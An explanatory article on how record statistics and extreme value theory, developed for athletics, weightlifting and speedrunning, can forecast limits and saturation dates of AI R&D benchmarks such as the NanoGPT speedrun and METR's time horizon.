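# Using sports record statistics to forecast when AI research benchmarks will saturate

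## Records, limits and saturation: what is being forecast

A sports record is the best performance anyone has achieved in an event under its rules. Statisticians have long used records to estimate the best possible performance and how soon the current record will be broken. The best score so far on an AI benchmark, a set of standard problems with a scoring rule, is a record in much the same sense. An AI R&D benchmark tests whether an AI system can do work that improves AI systems, such as speeding up the training of a language model. Many benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that they can no longer show improvement or distinguish better systems from worse ones. Record statistics may offer a way to forecast when this will happen.

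Companies and governments want such forecasts because they use benchmarks to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development, and a saturated benchmark no longer provides evidence of that. Outsiders have few other sources of evidence. Anthropic, an AI developer, gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

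Jaime Sevilla began applying record statistics to AI in 2021 with an analysis of speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a computer game in the least time. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, extended the work to machine-learning benchmarks, in what they believed was the first article on forecasting them. The work started with games for practical reasons. According to *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group where both worked, AI benchmarks use many different metrics and even the longest-running have only around a dozen improvements, while popular games have fifty or more.

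### Record series

A record series lists each successive best result in an event or benchmark and its date. The three latest entries for the men's marathon are Eliud Kipchoge's 2:01:09 (Berlin, 25 September 2022), Kelvin Kiptum's 2:00:35 (Chicago, 8 October 2023) and Sabastian Sawe's 1:59:30 (London, 26 April 2026). Kiptum lowered the record by 34 seconds after 378 days, and Sawe lowered it by 65 seconds after another 931 days.

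The record series leaves out nearly all the results in the event. World Athletics' *Ratified*, the press release that confirmed Sawe's record, also gives the times of the next two finishers in London, Yomif Kejelcha (1:59:41) and Jacob Kiplimo (2:00:28). Both men beat Kiptum's old mark, but neither appears in the series because Sawe finished ahead of them.

An AI example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026, over nearly a hundred records. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists every step since January 2025. About seven in ten of the 76 improvements cut the time by less than 2%, but the last two cut it by 41% and 83%. The time also rises slightly twice, from 176 to 179.8 and then 180.8 seconds,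 when contestants re-timed the 21st record with a new timing method and newer software. A record's position in its series, such as 21 here, is its record index. Forecasters can plot a series against the calendar or the record index, but a forecast by index gives the size of the next improvement without a date.

### Where the limit lies, and when a mark will fall

Forecasting the ultimate marathon record is a different problem from forecasting when a runner will reach a particular time, such as 1:59:00. The ultimate record is the best possible performance, either under present conditions or ever, depending on the model. Erdil and Sevilla split the dating problem into when the next improvement will come and how large it will be, because estimating the expected record on a given day requires both.

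Two forecasts can fit the same records and nearly agree on the next one, yet disagree widely about the limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a contest's record times are 100, 96 and 92.8 seconds, so the gains are 4 and 3.2 seconds. Forecaster A assumes that each gain is 80% of the one before. This puts the next record at 90.24 seconds and the limit at 80 seconds, because the future gains add up to a finite amount. Forecaster B assumes that the *k*th gain is 4 divided by *k* to the power 0.32. This rule fits the two known gains equally well and puts the next record at 89.99 seconds, but its gains add up without bound, so the only limit is zero.

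Conversely, two people may agree that nobody will ever run a marathon faster than 1:57 and still disagree by decades about when someone will first run one faster than 1:59, because the date depends on how many people try, how often and with what equipment.

### Three scales

What a limit would mean for an AI R&D benchmark depends on the scale that its designers chose.

A speedrun is measured by the time needed to reach a fixed target. Nobody will reach zero, and the true limit is some unknown positive time that depends on the hardware, the rules and what contestants think of trying. Brunborg's record shows the risk of estimating that limit from earlier records. The machines' ordinary processors had been mostly idle, and Brunborg used them to build a lookup table of which word fragments tend to follow which in the training text, then gave the model the most likely continuations as hints. An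 estimate based on earlier records would have described the limit of methods that left those processors idle. That limit may still be useful to know, but it is an ultimate record under present conditions rather than the true limit.

Other benchmarks consist of a fixed set of tasks, and many of these have a bounded score. The main score on MLE-bench, for example, is the share of its machine-learning competitions in which an AI agent does well enough for a medal. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, is an exception. A reference solution scores 1 and an agent that beats it scores higher, so the scoring rule sets no ceiling. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* contains 19 tasks drawn from the NanoGPT contest. In each, an agent starts from the previous record's training script and tries to reproduce the next improvement. These tasks stay fixed even if contestants improve the speedrun further.

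A bounded score has an official ceiling set by its scoring rule, usually 100%, but the practical ceiling may be lower, and by how much is uncertain. Erdil and Sevilla suspect that most benchmarks scored by error rate have some error that no system can remove, as would happen if the answer key contained mistakes. The same gain in points also removes a larger share of the remaining errors near the top. Moving from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of them, while moving from 50% to 52% removes one twenty-fifth. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the scores will therefore tend to misjudge the last stretch, which determines the saturation date.

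METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The scale has no upper bound, because there is always a longer task. Any limit would have to come from the AI systems themselves, as a task length at which they never reach 50% success however much their developers improve them. In practice, the supply of long tasks runs out well before that. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31.

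### What counts as saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found no agreed working definition of saturation. Researchers use the word when the best systems reach the ceiling, when they reach expert human level, or when the test stops separating the leading systems. These events can happen on quite different dates.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and skilled humans score 70% on it. The simplest form of Akhtar and colleagues' method checks whether the benchmark still separates systems by comparing the best score with the fifth-best. The squared standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. If the gap between the two scores is smaller than 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, it could easily be due to chance.

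| Month | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap | Gap needed to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 35% | 20 points | 13.5 points |
| 6 | 74% | 55% | 19 points | 13.0 points |
| 12 | 88% | 80% | 8 points | 10.1 points |
| 18 | 96% | 92% | 4 points | 6.6 points |
| 24 | 100% | 97% | 3 points | 3.3 points |

The best system passes the human experts by month 6, the test can no longer separate the top five systems by month 12, and scores reach the ceiling in month 24. Two people may agree about every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the benchmark saturated in month 6 or month 24.

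A benchmark can also stop separating systems before they get near expert level or the ceiling, as it would if five systems all scored around 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they reserve "saturation" for the case where the leading systems are indistinguishable and also near the ceiling. They reject human level as a criterion for saturation, since a benchmark may keep separating systems long after the best one has passed the experts. Stagnation may end when a new type of model scores well above the others.

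Their measurement is rougher than their definition. By default they replace *n* with its square root so that very large test sets do not dominate the result. In the invented example, 100 tasks would then count as 10, the gap needed in month 0 would be 43 points, and the benchmark would have failed the test from the start. They also use the highest score observed so far as the ceiling, so their index measures only how closely the leading scores bunch together. Their finding that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation therefore means that the top scores on those benchmarks are close together, with a generous allowance for noise. Three years earlier, Erdil and Sevilla had concluded that machine-learning benchmarks were far from saturation. Their data ended in November 2021, and by saturation they meant closeness to the lowest achievable error, so both results can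 be right.

Even a scale without a ceiling can stop separating systems. METR's extra tasks helped at first. They lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and calls the underlying benchmark nearly saturated. In November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, still described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

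### Scoring a forecast

A close fit to past records is little evidence that a model will forecast well, because, as Erdil and Sevilla point out, a modeller who can freely vary both the rate of attempts and the spread of their results can reproduce any series of records. Forecasters therefore test a model out of sample, fitting it to the early records only and measuring its errors in predicting the later ones. Erdil and Sevilla took 25 speedrunning categories with 1,731 records in total and fitted their model to the first ten records in each, which left 1,481 to predict. The machine-learning series were too short for that (the longest had 13 improvements), so they held back only the final improvement of each.

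A forecast's error means little without another forecast to compare it with. The usual comparison is the no-change baseline, the forecast that the current record will stand, which is often hard to beat. Kiptum's marathon record lasted 931 days, and on 875 of them it was correct to predict that the record would still stand eight weeks later. If forecasts are tested on each new record instead of on each date, the baseline is always wrong, by exactly the size of the improvement. It still does well late in a series, when improvements are tiny.

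The choice between squared and absolute errors can greatly change how good a forecasting model looks. On Brunborg's list, the no-change baseline misses each of the 76 improvements by its full size, usually a percent or two. When these errors are squared, the last two records account for about 96% of the total. A model that predicted the other 74 perfectly and did no better than the baseline on those two would therefore reduce the squared error by only about 4%, but it would cut the absolute error roughly in half. Erdil and Sevilla had a milder version of this problem in their speedrunning data, where a few large improvements that no model predicted well produced most of the squared error.

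A forecaster can also predict the next record well and still be wrong about the limit. Suppose the next record in the invented contest is 90.5 seconds. Forecaster A, who expected 90.24, is off by 0.26 seconds, B is off by 0.51, and the no-change baseline is off by 2.3. Both forecasters easily beat the baseline, yet they disagree about whether the contest has any limit above zero. Nobody can observe a limit directly, so the only decisive test of an estimated limit is a record that passes it, and if the estimate is low enough, that may never happen.

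## How often records fall when attempts are repeated

In the simplest model of a record series, every attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Skill and equipment never change, so records fall only by luck. Neither sport nor AI research works like this, but the model gives an exact expected frequency of new records, and the gap between that frequency and the one in a real series is a rough measure of how much has changed.

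### The 1/n rule

Suppose *n* attempts have taken place and no two results tie. All the results come from the same distribution, so the latest is as likely as any other to be the best of them, and its chance of being a record is 1/*n*. The first attempt is a record automatically, the second has an even chance and the tenth has a chance of one in ten. The expected number of records after *n* attempts is the sum of these chances:

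1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577

In 100 independent attempts drawn from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of records is 5.19, counting the first attempt, with a standard deviation of 1.88. The expected number rises to 7.49 for a thousand attempts and 14.39 for a million. According to Glick's *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (1978), people, including mathematicians, guess far too high.

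This rate does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on whether it has a limit, because the argument uses only the order of the results. If 1:57 were an absolute barrier in the marathon and runners never improved, records would still fall at the same rate, in ever smaller steps towards 1:57. Under this model, how often records fall therefore does not indicate where the limit lies.

Weather fits the rule well. Glick counted the record highs and lows for each month in 65 years of Vancouver rainfall, reading the years both forwards and backwards. The rule gives 4.76 records per sequence, and the 48 sequences averaged 4.77. Athletics records fall more often than the rule predicts. The statisticians F. G. Foster and A. Stuart had already noticed that records fell far more often in British athletics championships than in Oxford's annual rainfall. Since 100 draws from a fixed distribution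 have less than a 5% chance of producing ten or more records, a long list of records is evidence of something other than luck.

### Waiting for the next record

If the current record came at attempt *N*, the chance that it still stands after attempt *n* is *N*/*n*, the chance that the best of all *n* results is among the first *N*. It therefore has an even chance of surviving another *N* attempts. The average wait for the next record is infinite because the chance of survival shrinks slowly, but the median is finite. Glick gives the median wait after the second record as 4 attempts, and after the third to the eighth as 10, 26, 69, 183, 490 and 1,316, each about 2.7 times the one before.

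The ratio tends to *e*, or 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Erdil and Sevilla sketch a proof of the underlying result, which goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. They begin by replacing every result with its percentile, which leaves the order of results unchanged and makes all distributions alike. Given a record at attempt *N*, the chance that the next comes exactly *k* attempts later is

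*N* / ((*N* + *k*)(*N* + *k* − 1))

From this they calculate the average of ln(*N′*/*N*), where *N′* is the attempt that sets the next record. For large *N* it is close to the integral of ln(1 + *x*)/(1 + *x*)² from zero to infinity, which is 1. Each record therefore adds about 1 on average to the logarithm of the attempt number, so after *i* records the logarithm is about *i*. The steps vary randomly but are almost uncorrelated, so the spread of their sum grows only like the square root of *i* and becomes negligible compared with *i*. The *i*th root of the attempt number of the *i*th record therefore tends to *e*. The median step only doubles the attempt number, which adds 0.69 to the logarithm, but occasional very long waits raise the average increase to 1.

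A single pair of waits is poor evidence for or against this pattern. Kipchoge's marathon record lasted 378 days and Kiptum's lasted 931, a ratio of 2.5. This matches the median ratio for successive waits late in a series if attempts come at a steady rate. But even under the fixed-distribution model, the next wait is shorter than the last about 31% of the time.

The men's 100 m record fell in 2005, 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2009. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps between records in the speedrunning and machine-learning series they studied are roughly constant or grow slowly. They reject growth by a factor of *e* from one gap to the next, without running a statistical test.

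### More attempts, or better ones

Records might keep falling because more people try. *Records in a changing world* (Krug, 2007) reviews a model by the statistician Yang in which a new batch of attempts arrives each period, all from the same fixed distribution. The chance that the newest batch contains a new record is its share of all attempts ever made. If each batch is *g* times as large as the one before, that share settles at 1 − 1/*g*. If attempts double every year, records fall in half of all years, indefinitely.

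Yang estimated *g* at about 1.08 per four-year interval, which implies that the record in an event falls at about one Games in fourteen. Olympic records fall much more often than that, so Yang concluded that population growth was not enough to explain them.

Ballerini and Resnick responded with a model in which performance itself improves. Each result is a random draw plus a steady gain of *c* per event, and the chance of a record again settles at a constant, which rises with *c*. If the draws follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard description of the best of many results, that constant is 1 − exp(−*c*/*b*), where *b* measures the distribution's spread. When *c* is a tenth of *b*, 9.5% of events bring a record.

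If results follow a Gumbel distribution, nobody can tell from the records alone whether runners are getting better or more numerous. Multiplying the number of draws by *g* shifts the distribution of the best result by *b* ln *g*, where *b* is the scale parameter, without changing its shape. A field that doubles every year therefore produces statistically the same record series as a field of constant size that improves by 0.69*b* a year.

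In *On the Records*, Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas on 171 record series from sport, games, technology and laboratory evolution. Independent draws from a fixed distribution reproduced almost none of them. Yang's model implies exponentially distributed waiting times, which the researchers rejected for about 35% of the series. The other 65% give the model only weak support, since steady improvement can produce the same pattern of waiting times.

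Real attempts are not independent either. By Berdahl and colleagues' count, four athletes set 48 of the 55 records in the women's pole vault. *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering* reports statistically significant clustering of records in the mile, the marathon, the one-hour run and the long jump, and suggests that athletes take the current record to be the limit and try harder once it is broken. A recent record therefore raises the odds of another soon, whereas under the fixed-distribution model it would leave them unchanged.

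### Separating luck from improvement in athletics

A forecaster needs to know how many records luck alone would produce. Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, counted as real improvement only what the fixed-distribution model could not explain. They used the best result of every year, which gives much more information than the records alone. They treated these yearly bests as draws from a normal distribution, estimated its mean and standard deviation from an earlier period, and calculated the best result to expect from luck over the following years. For twelve years, this is about 1.63 standard deviations better than the mean.

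Their first data set covers 22 men's events at the German championships. They used 1973–1984 to predict the best result of 1985–1996. Three events show the range of outcomes:

| Event | Average yearly best, 1973–84 | Predicted best, 1985–96 | Actual best, 1985–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10.35 s | 10.15 ± 0.07 s | 10.16 s |
| Pole vault | 5.36 m | 5.60 ± 0.09 m | 5.70 m |
| 110 m hurdles | 13.91 s | 13.58 ± 0.11 s | 13.05 s |

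The margin is one standard deviation of the predicted best. The actual result fell within one margin in 13 events and within two in another five. In the remaining four, the 110 m hurdles, the discus, and the 20 km and 50 km walks, athletes did better than predicted by more than two margins.

Results may also have improved in some of the other 18 events. The average yearly best in the pole vault rose from 5.36 to 5.55 metres, a shift that luck would very rarely produce, yet the best vault stayed within two margins of the prediction. A single best result is an insensitive measure of improvement. Some of the apparent progress came from a change in who was competing. Gembris and colleagues note that athletes from the former East Germany dominated the walks just after reunification, and that the leading discus thrower, Lars Riedel, came from there too.

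Luck explains much less at world level. They used results from 1980–1989 to predict the best results of 1990–1999 in 19 events, and 11 of the actual results fell outside two margins. Nine were better than predicted, eight of them in running. In the 5,000 m, the predicted best speed was 6.44 metres per second and the actual one was 6.58, about 17 seconds faster over the distance. The other two, in the discus and the hammer, were worse than predicted. Their tests for breaks in the trend suggested that doping and doping controls partly explain such shifts. A 1989 forecast that assumed a fixed distribution would have been badly wrong about distance running but about right for the high jump.

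### Seventy-seven records

The same rule implies an absurd number of attempts for the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. For the rule to give 77 expected records, ln *n* must be about 76.4, so *n* is about 1.5 × 10³³ attempts. Even if the contestants had been three standard deviations luckier than average, they would have needed about 5 × 10²³ attempts.

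A growing number of contestants can explain why records kept arriving at short intervals, but not how many there were. The expected number of records from a fixed distribution depends only on the total number of attempts, not on when they were made. If an attempt means an actual training run, the distribution must have shifted.

This is unsurprising because contestants usually start from the code behind the current record and change something, so each success improves the starting point for the next attempt. If, for illustration, one serious change in ten helps, 77 records would take about 770 attempts, and the chance of success need not fall as the number of records grows. It may still fall if good changes run out, but that would be a fact about training language models, not a consequence of the 1/*n* rule.

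### Ideas as draws

Economists have tried modeling research as a rapidly growing number of draws from a fixed distribution. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers sample possible production techniques, and a technique matters only if it beats the best one known, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

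Under the 1/*n* rule, the number of records in a year is roughly the yearly increase in ln *n*, where *n* is the total number of draws. If *n* grows by a constant percentage each year, that increase is constant, so an ever larger research effort yields a steady flow of breakthroughs. Steady productivity growth also requires the distribution to have a Pareto tail, in which the share of techniques better than *x* falls as a power of *x*. Each breakthrough then brings, on average, the same percentage gain. With a thinner tail, such as that of the normal distribution, the same growth in draws would bring smaller and smaller percentage gains.

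In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) is uncomfortable assuming a Pareto tail and uses combinations instead. If researchers know *N* ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each one, there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, and when *N* grows by a constant percentage, even a thin-tailed distribution gives steady growth.

If a NanoGPT training script could use or omit each of about 110 techniques, there would be 1.3 × 10³³ possible scripts. Drawing that many at random would produce an expected 77 records. But Jones assumes that researchers learn how good every combination is, and NanoGPT contestants can have tried only a minute fraction of theirs. If they find good combinations without trying the rest, they are not drawing at random.

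Jones also answers the objection that the distribution of ideas obviously shifts. New ideas become ingredients for later ones, so the smartphone had to wait for the telephone and the semiconductor even if the full set of possible technologies never changed. A shift in a contest's distribution and growth in its stock of ingredients may therefore be partly two descriptions of the same change.

The flow of breakthroughs is constant in Kortum's model but rises exponentially in Jones's. As evidence for the rise, Jones cites long-run increases in patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. But these are counts of what people chose to patent or publish, and patenting habits may have changed along with the supply of ideas.

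Erdil and Sevilla object that a modeller with enough freedom can make search models of this kind reproduce any series of records. The modeller can match the dates by assuming that the total number of draws reaches *e* to the power *r* on the day of the *r*th record. The sizes can be matched by choosing a tail in which a share of 1 in *e* to the power *r* lies beyond the *r*th record. This works for the marathon, for NanoGPT or for invented numbers, provided each record is better than the last.

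The objection is much weaker if somebody counts the attempts, because the modeller can then no longer choose how fast the number of draws grows. Sports federations can at least count entrants. As METR points out, the public history of the NanoGPT contest contains only the successes, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. Counts are beginning to appear for work done by AI agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a related contest. That many draws from a fixed distribution would produce about ten records.

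## Estimating a limit from the best performances

The distances between the best results can be used to estimate a limit, which the 1/*n* rule cannot do because it uses only their order. Suppose we rank the world's sprinters and measure how much speed is gained each time the rank halves, from 1,000th to 500th, from 500th to 250th and so on. If every halving brings the same gain, the ranking gives no evidence of a limit. If each halving brings only 87% as much as the one before, the gains add up to a finite total, about 7.7 times the first one, as Forecaster A's gains did in the invented contest. At 93%, the total is about 14.3 times the first gain.

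Statisticians can estimate a limit from the best performances using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. Insurers use it to price the risk of rare disasters such as burst dykes. John Einmahl and Jan Magnus applied it to 28 athletics events, 14 for men and 14 for women, in *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2008), first released as a working paper in 2006. They did not use the dates of past records.

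### From race times to a limit

Einmahl and Magnus took one personal best per athlete. For the men's 100 m this gave them 970 times between 9.77 and 10.30 seconds, according to Tilburg University's press release. Official times come in hundredths of a second, so many athletes share the same time. Einmahl and Magnus spread these ties evenly over the rounding interval, so two sprinters with 10.05 became 10.0475 and 10.0525. They then converted times to speeds, because the theory deals with largest values. A 100 m time of *t* seconds is an average speed of 360/*t* km/h.

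The theory concerns the largest of *n* independent results. As *n* grows, this maximum moves towards the end of the distribution, so statisticians rescale it by subtracting one number, *b*ₙ, and dividing by another, *a*ₙ, which is positive. If the rescaled maximum settles into any distribution that still varies, that distribution must, up to shift and scale, belong to the family

*G*(*x*) = exp(−(1 + γ*x*)^(−1/γ)), for 1 + γ*x* > 0

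The central limit theorem is the corresponding result for averages. The extreme value index, γ, describes the shape of the tail. When γ = 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−exp(−*x*)). According to *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics* (Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana, 2011), the tail has a finite end if γ is negative and no end if γ is positive. If γ is zero, the end may be finite or infinite.

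For practical work the same result gives the number of performances faster than a speed *x*, far out in the tail:

number above *x* ≈ *k* · (1 + γ(*x* − *b*)/*a*)^(−1/γ)

Here *k* is the number of top results that the statistician keeps, *b* is the threshold speed just below them, and *a* is a scale in km/h. If γ is negative, the expression in brackets reaches zero at *x* = *b* − *a*/γ. Converting this endpoint speed back to a time gives the estimated ultimate record.

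The Tilburg studies estimate γ with the moment estimator, which Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan published in 1989. For each of the top *k* speeds, take the natural logarithm of its ratio to the threshold *b*. Let *M*₁ be the average of these *k* logarithms and *M*₂ the average of their squares. Then

*V* = 1 / (2(1 − *M*₁²/*M*₂))

estimated γ = *M*₁ + 1 − *V*

estimated endpoint = *b* · (1 − *M*₁*V*/γ)

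The estimate of γ depends mainly on the ratio *M*₁²/*M*₂. If the results thin out exponentially above the threshold, the ratio is ½, *V* is 1 and the estimate is close to zero. If they are spread evenly up to a fixed limit, the ratio is ¾, *V* is 2 and the estimate is close to −1. Elite sprinting is much closer to the first case.

This example uses invented averages to show how the formulas behave. The threshold is 35.60 km/h (10.11 seconds) and *M*₁ is 0.0100, so the top results are on average about 1% faster than the threshold. Only *M*₂ changes from row to row.

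| *M*₂ | Estimated γ | Endpoint | As a 100 m time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000170 | −0.204 | 37.72 km/h | 9.54 s |
| 0.000175 | −0.157 | 38.25 km/h | 9.41 s |
| 0.000180 | −0.115 | 39.08 km/h | 9.21 s |
| 0.000200 | +0.010 | none | none |

A 6% rise in *M*₂ lowers the limit by a third of a second, and an 18% rise removes it entirely. *M*₂ averages squares, so it depends heavily on the few fastest runs. The endpoint also goes to infinity as γ approaches zero from below. For this reason *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026), a study of Olympic weightlifting, reports the median limit, the probability that a limit exists, and the probability that it lies within a given percentage of the heaviest lift. In the women's 86 kg clean and jerk, the median limit is 187 kg, against a best lift of 161 kg. The probability that a limit exists is 94%, and the probabilities that it lies within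 10%, 25% and 50% of the best lift are 2%, 83% and 92%.

### Five answers for the 100 metres

The first row of that table matches a published estimate, since a speed of 37.72 km/h gives a 100-meter time of 9.54 seconds. Einmahl and He (2025) made that estimate in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, using the top 5% of 25,244 men's times, and found an index γ of about −0.20. They plot speed against rank raised to the power −γ, which is roughly the fifth root of the rank here. The points lie close to a straight line, and the line's value at rank zero is the estimated limit.

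Einmahl and Smeets (2011) made an earlier estimate in *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory*, using personal bests from January 1991 to June 2008. They left out older times because doping controls had been inadequate. They later extended the men's data to July 2012, according to *UvT-econometricians* in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers. Gruisen's bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), repeated the study of all 28 events with data to May 2017.

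| Source | Men's data | Men's limit | Women's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 970 personal bests, to 2005 | 9.29 s | 10.11 s |
| Einmahl and Smeets | personal bests, 1991–2008 | 9.51 s | 10.33 s |
| Univers | 1,034 personal bests, 1991–2012 | 9.36 s | not given |
| Gruisen | 1,217 personal bests, to 2017 | 9.55 s | 10.29 s |
| Einmahl and He | 25,244 times by 5,618 men, 1991–2023 | 9.56 s | 10.34 s |

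The men's world record is Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds, from 2009. The estimated limits range from 0.29 seconds below it in the first row to 0.02 below it in the last. Einmahl and Smeets's first sample ended before Bolt's run, and adding four more years of results, including that run, moved their estimate by 0.15 seconds. The 2012 and 2017 estimates differ by 0.19 seconds, although both use similar lists of about a thousand men with the same fastest time. Most of that gap must come from how the statisticians handled the tail of the distribution.

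The last estimate is the most credible, because it uses more than twenty times as many results as the first. Einmahl and He describe 9.56 as in effect a 50% bound, so a runner might well beat it, and they put a 95% bound at 9.49. The limits of 9.29 and 9.36 are both faster than that. For women the 95% bound is 10.20, against Florence Griffith Joyner's record of 10.49 from 1988. Her run predates the data, in which the fastest time is 10.54, but the estimated limit is faster than both times. Einmahl and He attribute the wider margin for women partly to the smaller sample of 11,654 times by 2,528 athletes.

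### How much of the tail to use

Any such estimate depends on *k*, the number of top results used. A small *k* makes the estimate noisy, while a large *k* biases it by including more ordinary performances, for which the tail formula is a poor approximation. The theory requires only that *k* grow with the sample size while its share of the sample shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't determine whether to use the top 3% or 7% of a particular list.

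Using the fastest 5% of the men's times, Einmahl and He get a limit of 9.54 and a 95% bound of 9.47. They prefer to take the median of the estimates for all values of *k* from 3% to 7% of the sample, which gives 9.56 and 9.49. The choice matters more for women, moving the limit from 10.29 to 10.34 and the bound from 10.11 to 10.20. These shifts are small because the samples are large.

Einmahl and Smeets chose *k* by minimising an estimate of the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. *How Fast the Fastest Human Would Run 100m?*, a Freakonometrics blog post, reproduces their analysis in code and shows how much judgement remains. A plot of the index against *k* is extremely erratic until the ties are smoothed, and then has two fairly level stretches, at *k* between 50 and 80 and between 110 and 200. The code fixes the index at −0.2 and averages only the endpoints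 between 37.6 and 38 km/h. Those speeds correspond to times between 9.57 and 9.47 seconds, so the estimate had to be close to 9.5 seconds.

Gruisen averaged three estimators over the first range of *k* where all of them looked stable, 175 to 475, and called this procedure "semi-subjective". It gave an index of −0.29 for the men's 100 m, compared with Einmahl and Magnus's −0.11. Gruisen attributed the difference to the athletes added since 2005, most of whom had joined the bottom of the list. This made the top performers look more isolated and moved the estimated limit closer to them.

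Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues replaced judging a plot by eye with a rule that picks the *k* at which several estimators agree most closely. They applied it to six men's indoor events. In the 1,500 m it gave an extreme value index of −0.38. Fitting the full extreme value distribution to all 296 runners on the same list gave −0.06, with a limit of 28.33 km/h, or about 3:10.6 for a distance whose best time was 3:31.2. The 95% intervals for the two indices do not overlap. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the full-distribution fit in all six events, so −0.38 is the better estimate. In simulations the researchers found the endpoint estimators "quite erratic" and wrote that statisticians urgently needed better ones. Without a correction, these estimators can even put the limit below a result already achieved.

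Another option, which Leonelli uses, is to estimate the threshold together with the other parameters, so that uncertainty about where the tail begins widens the final interval. When he held the threshold at a fixed quantile instead, the limits he estimated from best lifts alone changed by up to 10 kg.

### Marathons, long jumps and missing limits

Estimates for other events help check whether the method is plausible. From the personal bests of 1,546 men and 1,024 women, Einmahl and Magnus concluded that the marathon record could improve by at most 49 seconds for men and about nine minutes for women. The resulting limits, 2:04:06 and 2:06:35, are only 2% apart, while the men's and women's limits for the 100 m are almost 9% apart. Men and women are unlikely to be so nearly equal over 42 km, so the men's limit was probably too slow, the women's too fast, or both. With data to 2017, Gruisen put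 the limits at 1:59:55 for men and 2:15:17 for women. Sawe's 1:59:30 has since beaten both estimates of the men's limit.

For some events the method gives no limit. Einmahl and Magnus dropped both pole vaults because the data did not meet the theory's basic condition. In five more events, the men's 400 m and the 10 km and long jump for both sexes, they could not rule out an index of zero or above. Gruisen's list of such events was different and included the men's high jump, for which Einmahl and Magnus had estimated a limit of 2.50 metres. Nobody thinks that people can jump arbitrarily high, so an index near zero means only that the data do not determine where the limit is.

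For the long jump, Gruisen found a clearly negative index indoors but not outdoors, and suggested wind as the cause. Random variation in conditions can make the limit of a distribution harder to locate, because some good jumps become longer than the jumper's ability alone would allow. In Gruisen's simulations, adding random errors to data with a known endpoint made the standard estimators overshoot it by a wide margin.

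Luck has a similar effect in weightlifting. A lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts, declares the weight before each attempt, and gets credit for the heaviest success. Leonelli estimates each lifter's true maximum on the day from 117,892 attempts, using both the outcomes and the weights the athletes chose. For men weighing 110 kg, the estimated limit from the best lifts alone is 212 kg in the snatch and 257 kg in the clean and jerk. The full model gives 206 and 245 kg, while the best actual lifts are 200 and 242 kg. The full model's estimates are lower because it accounts for luck in the best lifts, which overstate the athletes' ability. On 76% to 84% of the very best days, the athlete succeeded on the final attempt at a weight they would make about half the time.

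Results can therefore slightly exceed a limit on ability. In 2017 a man weighing 94 kg clean and jerked 233 kg, 5.2 kg above Leonelli's ceiling for that bodyweight and year. Luck on a single attempt could easily account for the excess. A forecast of future records needs to add an allowance for that luck to the estimated limit on ability.

### Thirty results by one champion

The early Tilburg studies used one time per athlete because the theory assumes independent draws from one distribution. Einmahl and He relaxed this assumption, using up to five annual bests per athlete and giving each athlete a separate distribution with its own endpoint. They defined the ultimate record as the best of these endpoints.

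Top sprinters do differ from one another in this way. For a typical time among the fastest 1,000, 63% of the same runner's other times are also in the fastest 1,000. If all the sprinters were alike, the figure would be about 4%. Allowing for these differences reduced the variance of the estimate by about 35%.

Leonelli's results suggest the opposite. When he treated every competition day as an independent draw, the best lifts gave a 93% probability of a finite limit for men in the snatch and nearly 100% in the clean and jerk. When he linked results from the same athlete, the probabilities fell to 82% and 79%. Thirty results from one champion describe only one person, and a few champions are not enough to show where the population's tail ends. Including the attempts and declared weights made a finite limit nearly certain again, because they add information about each lifter.

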